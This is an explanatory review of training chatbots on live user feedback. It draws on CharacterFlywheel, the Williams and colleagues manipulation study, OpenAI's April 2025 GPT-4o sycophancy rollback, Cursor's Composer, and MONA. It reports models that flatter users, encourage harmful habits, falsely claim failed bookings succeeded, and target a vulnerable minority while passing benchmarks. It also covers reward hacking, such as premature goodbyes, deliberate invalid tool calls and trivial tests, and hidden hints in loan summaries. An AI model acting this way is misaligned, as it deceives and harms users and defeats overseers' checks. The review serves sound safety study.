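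### Which later results are informative

Participants in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study said they revised their ratings because they had checked other sources or reviewed their options, not just because time had passed. A later judgement is therefore better evidence if the user has learned something since the earlier one.

Other delayed signals, such as whether a user returns, do not require the user to have learned anything. People may return to an assistant because its advice worked or because it is pleasant company. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who like the product are likely both to react and to return. The researchers also warn that retention is hard to model because it depends little on any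 single response.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for continuous updates. It describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The researchers retrained their reward model as new comparisons arrived and tested each version of the reward model on every batch. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on comparisons of the final response in stored conversations.

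| Reward model's latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did little better than chance on comparisons collected less than a month later, but its accuracy then stayed flat. If steady change in the policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling, so differences between the batches probably explain part of the drop.

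Nie and colleagues also trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and one on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Among people who used the chatbots at all, those given the first copy used them 10.6% more than those given the second.

Both results support using recent data, but neither requires users to supply the reward. Trained annotators made the comparisons, judging how engaging the responses were. A developer can therefore accept the premise about continuous updates and still pay labellers to make the judgements.

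### How a policy can gain by changing its users

Even if all three premises were true, a policy that maximises users' future reactions could gain by changing the users as well as by serving them. Suppose someone shows an assistant a flawed business plan in two sessions, a week apart, and each time the assistant can either be frank about the flaws or flatter the user. At first the user is wary of praise and would rate frankness 0.7 and flattery 0.6. If the assistant is frank, the user stays wary and next week would rate frankness 0.7 and flattery 0.5. If it flatters, the user grows attached to the plan and next week would rate frankness 0.4 and flattery 0.9.

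| First session | Second session | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Frank | 0.7 + 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Frank | Flattering | 0.7 + 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | Frank | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 0.6 + 0.9 | 1.5 |

A policy that maximises each rating separately is frank both times, while one that maximises the total flatters both times, because flattery lowers the first rating but makes the user easier to please later. If the later rating is weighted by γ, flattery gives the higher total when 0.6 + 0.9γ exceeds 0.7 + 0.7γ, that is, when γ is above 0.5.

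Fresh labels would not help, because the ratings are sincere. They would only confirm that the user now likes being flattered.

A developer also cannot simply rule out policies that change users, because good teaching changes them too. An assistant that made the user work through a balance sheet might score 0.6 in the first session and 0.9 in the second, when the user can follow a much better analysis. The total is again 1.5. The ratings cannot distinguish the two cases because they contain no evidence about the plan or what the user has learned.

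### Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such strategies. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and used language models to simulate users. In each round, the current policy talked to the simulated users, who gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the policy on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs.

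The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings. In two settings, the policy gave a single response to users who wanted encouragement for a harmful habit or agreement with a political view. In the other two, it had longer conversations with users who wanted to book a ticket through a tool that failed without their seeing it, or who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

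When all the users rewarded such bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. With the undecided users, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful action, because those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. As in the flattery example, the policy got better ratings by changing what the user did next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a good experience is unrealistic.

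In a later experiment, only some users in the harmful-habit setting were manipulable. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the manipulable users were not described as gullible.

Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. Suppose 1% of conversations discuss a harmful habit, 2% of the users in those conversations are manipulable, and the policy misbehaves with 90% of those manipulable users. A reviewer reading conversations at random would find about one bad case in every 5,600 conversations.

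The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results:

- **Safety data.** They mixed standard safety comparisons into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the harmful-habit setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- **Filtering.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the policy trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.
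- **Benchmarks.** Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. For the policy that targeted 2% of users, the scores were the same as before training.

Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Runs that rewarded up to ten steps of conversation were unstable and did not produce clearly worse behaviour than runs with one or two steps, so the study does not show that longer horizons make manipulation worse.

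The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the weaknesses into them. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a policy to find and target a vulnerable minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward such treatment. Williams and colleagues also note that paid labelling normally provides some protection, because the policy usually has no information about the labeller who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share. When users give the feedback, their own messages provide the policy with information about them.

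### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

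OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good before release, as did its A/B test, which gave different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compared the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

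OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after the withdrawal. It also committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

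A longer horizon might not have prevented the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the sycophantic version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. Return visits are a later signal than a thumbs-up, but they also favoured the sycophantic version.

The episode is evidence about rewarding a model for users' approval, not about policies that plan ahead. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as rating responses to a prompt and does not mention rewards from later sessions. The incentive to flatter may therefore have come entirely from users who already liked flattery.

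OpenAI remained interested in learning from users' choices. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) attributed much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on the responses users picked in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. It also reported that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

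### Gains and exploited rewards in other products

Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They compared two versions that gave the hearts different weights with one that ignored them, testing each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
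|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users give hearts when they leave. The policy learned to say goodbye too early, in some cases at every turn, which gets hearts without giving users anything they wanted. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

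In the CharacterFlywheel project, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the chatbots in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used them and a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged with them. The exception was version 12, with which active users engaged 2.9% less. The reward model had rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. The A/B tests measured engagement, so even the successful versions may not have left people better off.

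Nie and colleagues also modelled users' reactions directly, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the models scored long answers above questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, so the models also scored flattery highly.

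Programming tools have a more concrete signal to learn from. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

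Composer exploited its reward too. The training code at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. They argue that live users make cheating easier to notice, because people trying to get work done complain when a model doesn't help them.

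That argument holds better for code than for conversation. Programmers can see that their program fails whatever the model's tone, but users who have come to enjoy flattery have no reason to complain. Even in programming, a higher approval rate can mislead. After Cursor used similar training for Tab, its code-completion model, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users gave it as many opportunities as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions rather than more useful code.

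### A short horizon as a safeguard

In the business plan example, the policy flatters only if the second rating counts towards the first decision. This suggests keeping the horizon short on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards towards each action. For action a in situation s, MONA instead maximises

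r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves future prospects. The policy can still learn to take a step that pays off later, such as asking for an error message, but only if the overseer expects it to pay off. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a policy trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards.

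In one experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained with MONA on the same scores, the model earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests it hadn't seen.

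MONA's protection depends on how approval is determined. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision, and under ordinary training the model learned to hint at it through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this when a judge read the summary and gave the approval. The hints returned when approval was instead the score of a frozen model's decision on the loan. Farquhar and colleagues raise this as a problem for hindsight feedback in general, because it bases approval on outcomes.

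The main objection to a short horizon, which Farquhar and colleagues accept, is that it gives up good plans as well as bad ones. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. They consider MONA unnecessary for current systems and intend it for future ones whose plans people cannot evaluate. Trusting an incomprehensible plan is also less risky in Go, where the reward is exact, than under a faulty reward. A long horizon is easiest to defend where the outcome is measured by something other than the user's opinion, such as whether a repaired program runs.

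MONA also does not prevent harm done in a single step. It would not have stopped Williams and colleagues' policy from encouraging harmful habits, since each of those conversations had only one response. An overseer who likes flattery would still approve of flattering responses under MONA.

Standard RLHF with offline labels already resembles MONA, since it rewards single responses that labellers judge partly by what they expect to follow. But developers can bring back a longer horizon when they choose which version to release. Nie and colleagues optimised single responses in training but used A/B tests to judge each version by a week of use. A version that made people more dependent over that week would have looked better. Choosing among a few versions is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, but it was enough to favour the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

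### What stored comparisons avoid

Stored comparisons are fixed before training, so developers can inspect them and the policy cannot change the preferences they record. The dataset may still reflect labellers' preference for flattery, but developers can measure that preference, as Sharma and colleagues did, and adjust the reward. They cannot do this in advance for preferences that a policy creates in users while learning from them.

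Stored user data go stale, perhaps within weeks, judging by the CharacterFlywheel accuracies. They are also less neutral than comparisons by paid labellers, because an earlier policy may already have influenced the users who supplied the data.

It is not yet clear how much developers lose by training on a fixed set of user conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains from training on such a set and predicts major further gains if the model keeps learning after release, but its experiments do not test that prediction.

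### Designs in between

As a compromise, developers can update the policy in rounds, as they do with labelled comparisons, and check each version before releasing it. Even Cursor's five-hour cycle includes automatic tests. Longer delays leave time for human review, but reviewers need to know what to look for. OpenAI had time to notice the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some of its testers partly did, but it had no rule for stopping the release because of their doubts.

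Evaluations work better if training cannot influence them. Nie and colleagues keep test conversations separate from training conversations, and compare reward models' results on users' prompts with their results on internal testers' prompts. Since version 12, if a new version wins more than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, they have treated this as a sign of over-optimisation instead of success. The figure comes from experience with a handful of releases. Williams and colleagues' results suggest a further test, in which the same request comes from users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. This could reveal a policy that treats those users differently, which a general benchmark would miss.

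Developers can also limit which user signals they train on and how they use them. Han and colleagues look for signals that are common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Heart reactions met these criteria, but the model still learned to say goodbye when trained on them. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would stop the policy from sacrificing helpfulness to earn hearts. Nie and colleagues go further and keep users' reactions out of the reinforcement learning reward. They use predicted reactions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, where the policy imitates selected responses and has less opportunity to exploit prediction errors.

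Developers could also reserve users' reactions for checking new versions. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change later measured in users' reactions. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so developers would have to measure the correlation again before relying on it for a policy that had.
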